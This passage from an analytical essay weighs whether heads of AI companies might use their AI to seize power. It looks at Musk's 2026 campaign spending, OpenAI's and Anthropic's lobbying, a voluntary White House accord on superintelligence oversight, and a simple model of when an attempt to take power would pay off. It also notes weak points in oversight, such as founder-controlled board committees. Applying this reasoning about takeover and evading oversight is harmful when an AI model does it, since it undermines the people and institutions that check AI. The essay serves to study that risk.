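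Musk's spending fits his own account, that he was trying to hold the Senate, better than it fits a wish to protect his Texas factories. He gave $5 million to the governor, Greg Abbott, who had supported his projects, and put about $212 million behind Paxton, who could not grant state tax breaks as a senator. Musk may still have had a business motive, since his companies also have billions of dollars in federal contracts and Abbott may have seemed less in need of help. Two Democrats in Congress have proposed a law to limit political donations by the executives and major shareholders of federal contractors. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's MAGA Denial Raises a Bigger Question* (2026) says the bill's sponsors cite Musk as a reason for it, but the proposal is not a finding that he did anything wrong.

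The clearest evidence for a business motive would be a leader who stopped donating once nothing threatened the company, while a leader who kept donating to a cause that made the company less valuable would be the clearest evidence against it.

### Calls for democratic control, and the lobbying record

In the blog post where he said nobody should have the "ring of power", Altman also wrote, "It is important that the democratic process remains more powerful than companies." Platformer compares this statement with what OpenAI did when legislators tried to regulate AI. The company lobbied against a California bill on safety standards, which the governor vetoed, and lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It backed an Illinois bill that would protect AI companies from liability for serious harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or on purpose.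 It also had a sheriff serve a subpoena on an advocate of another California bill, as part of an inquiry into whether Musk was directing or influencing nonprofits.

Platformer's writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. He also grants that lobbying is to some extent part of the democratic process. A person can sincerely want elected governments to have the last word and still think a particular bill is bad. Altman would give stronger evidence of sincerity by campaigning for a binding law that cost OpenAI money or limited his own authority.

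Amodei's conduct is closer to what he has said. He has called for laws that would restrict his own company, and both he and Anthropic have funded groups that support such laws. This probably made them less welcome in Washington, where Trump's allies were already hostile to him. But a company that already takes expensive precautions may gain from a law that makes its competitors take them too. OpenAI's chief revenue officer told her staff that Anthropic's story rested on "the idea that a small group of elites should control AI". A former OpenAI policy researcher called this a caricature. Anthropic has also lobbied in the usual way, and after a dispute with the Pentagon it hired a firm with strong ties to Trump.

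Neither record is strong evidence of whether these leaders would ever seize power, because most of the bills concern safety testing, transparency and liability. Someone could support or oppose all of them whether or not they wanted to rule. A more relevant test is whether a leader supports rules that would stop company heads, including that leader, from using their companies' AI in secret.

### The White House accord

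On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of oversight at each company, which IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* lists as internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to check that the company fixes any problems.

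The accord is voluntary and the government can't enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord could still have some legal effect. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Within a week, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

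The leaders gave up almost nothing by signing, so their signatures don't show that they welcome limits on themselves. Someone who wanted to seize power would have signed too, since refusing would have attracted attention. The companies' next actions will be better evidence, especially whether auditors can see how senior executives use the most capable systems. The board committee may be the weakest of the four layers because, at a company whose founder controls the board, committee members would owe their seats to one of the people they were supposed to check.

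On the same day, Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which looks more like a sacrifice. But Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay may not have left it short of money.

### Whether lawful influence is enough

Krcmaric and colleagues think American billionaires rarely run for office because they can get what they want without it. The same reasoning could apply to seizing power. Earlier, we imagined a leader who valued control as much as going from $1 million to $100 billion and had none of it yet. That leader needed a 38% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. If the leader already had 80% of the control they wanted by lawful means, and would lose it by trying and failing, they would need a 69% chance. If they had only 10%, they would need a 42% chance.

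Lawful influence could make seizing power much less attractive, even to someone who loved power. But that influence can be unreliable, as the 2026 elections showed. Musk outspent every other donor, lost almost everywhere, and concluded that "American elections are not just about money." Leading the Future beat Bores but could not stop voters from distrusting AI. The group says it will keep spending in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

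Seizing power would let leaders win without persuading anyone, which donations did not. If leaders were inclined to seize power when lawful influence failed them, a defeat like this would be a dangerous moment. Musk had reason to be alarmed, because Democrats in Congress were expected to investigate him and the new governor of Texas had promised to freeze approvals for data centres. The next day, SpaceX shares fell 3.8% and Tesla shares fell 3.3%. If nearly all of his $875 billion was in those two companies, he lost around $30 billion on paper, about 60 times what he had given to the campaigns.

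He joked about it online, said he should have spent less, and went back to work. By the end of November he was spending a holiday weekend with Trump. One donor's reaction to one election is limited evidence, particularly as no AI system yet exists that could have given him another option. But we would expect this reaction from someone who could lose without serious harm, since he was still the richest man in the world and there will be another election in two years.

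Losing a political fight was dangerous for Khodorkovsky, and a leader who expected an elected government to treat him the same way would have more reason to resist it. In January 2026 Musk wrote that "America is toast if the radical left wins." After the Democrats had won, he said he expected the new governor to be "quite moderate" and that "things will be fine in Texas."
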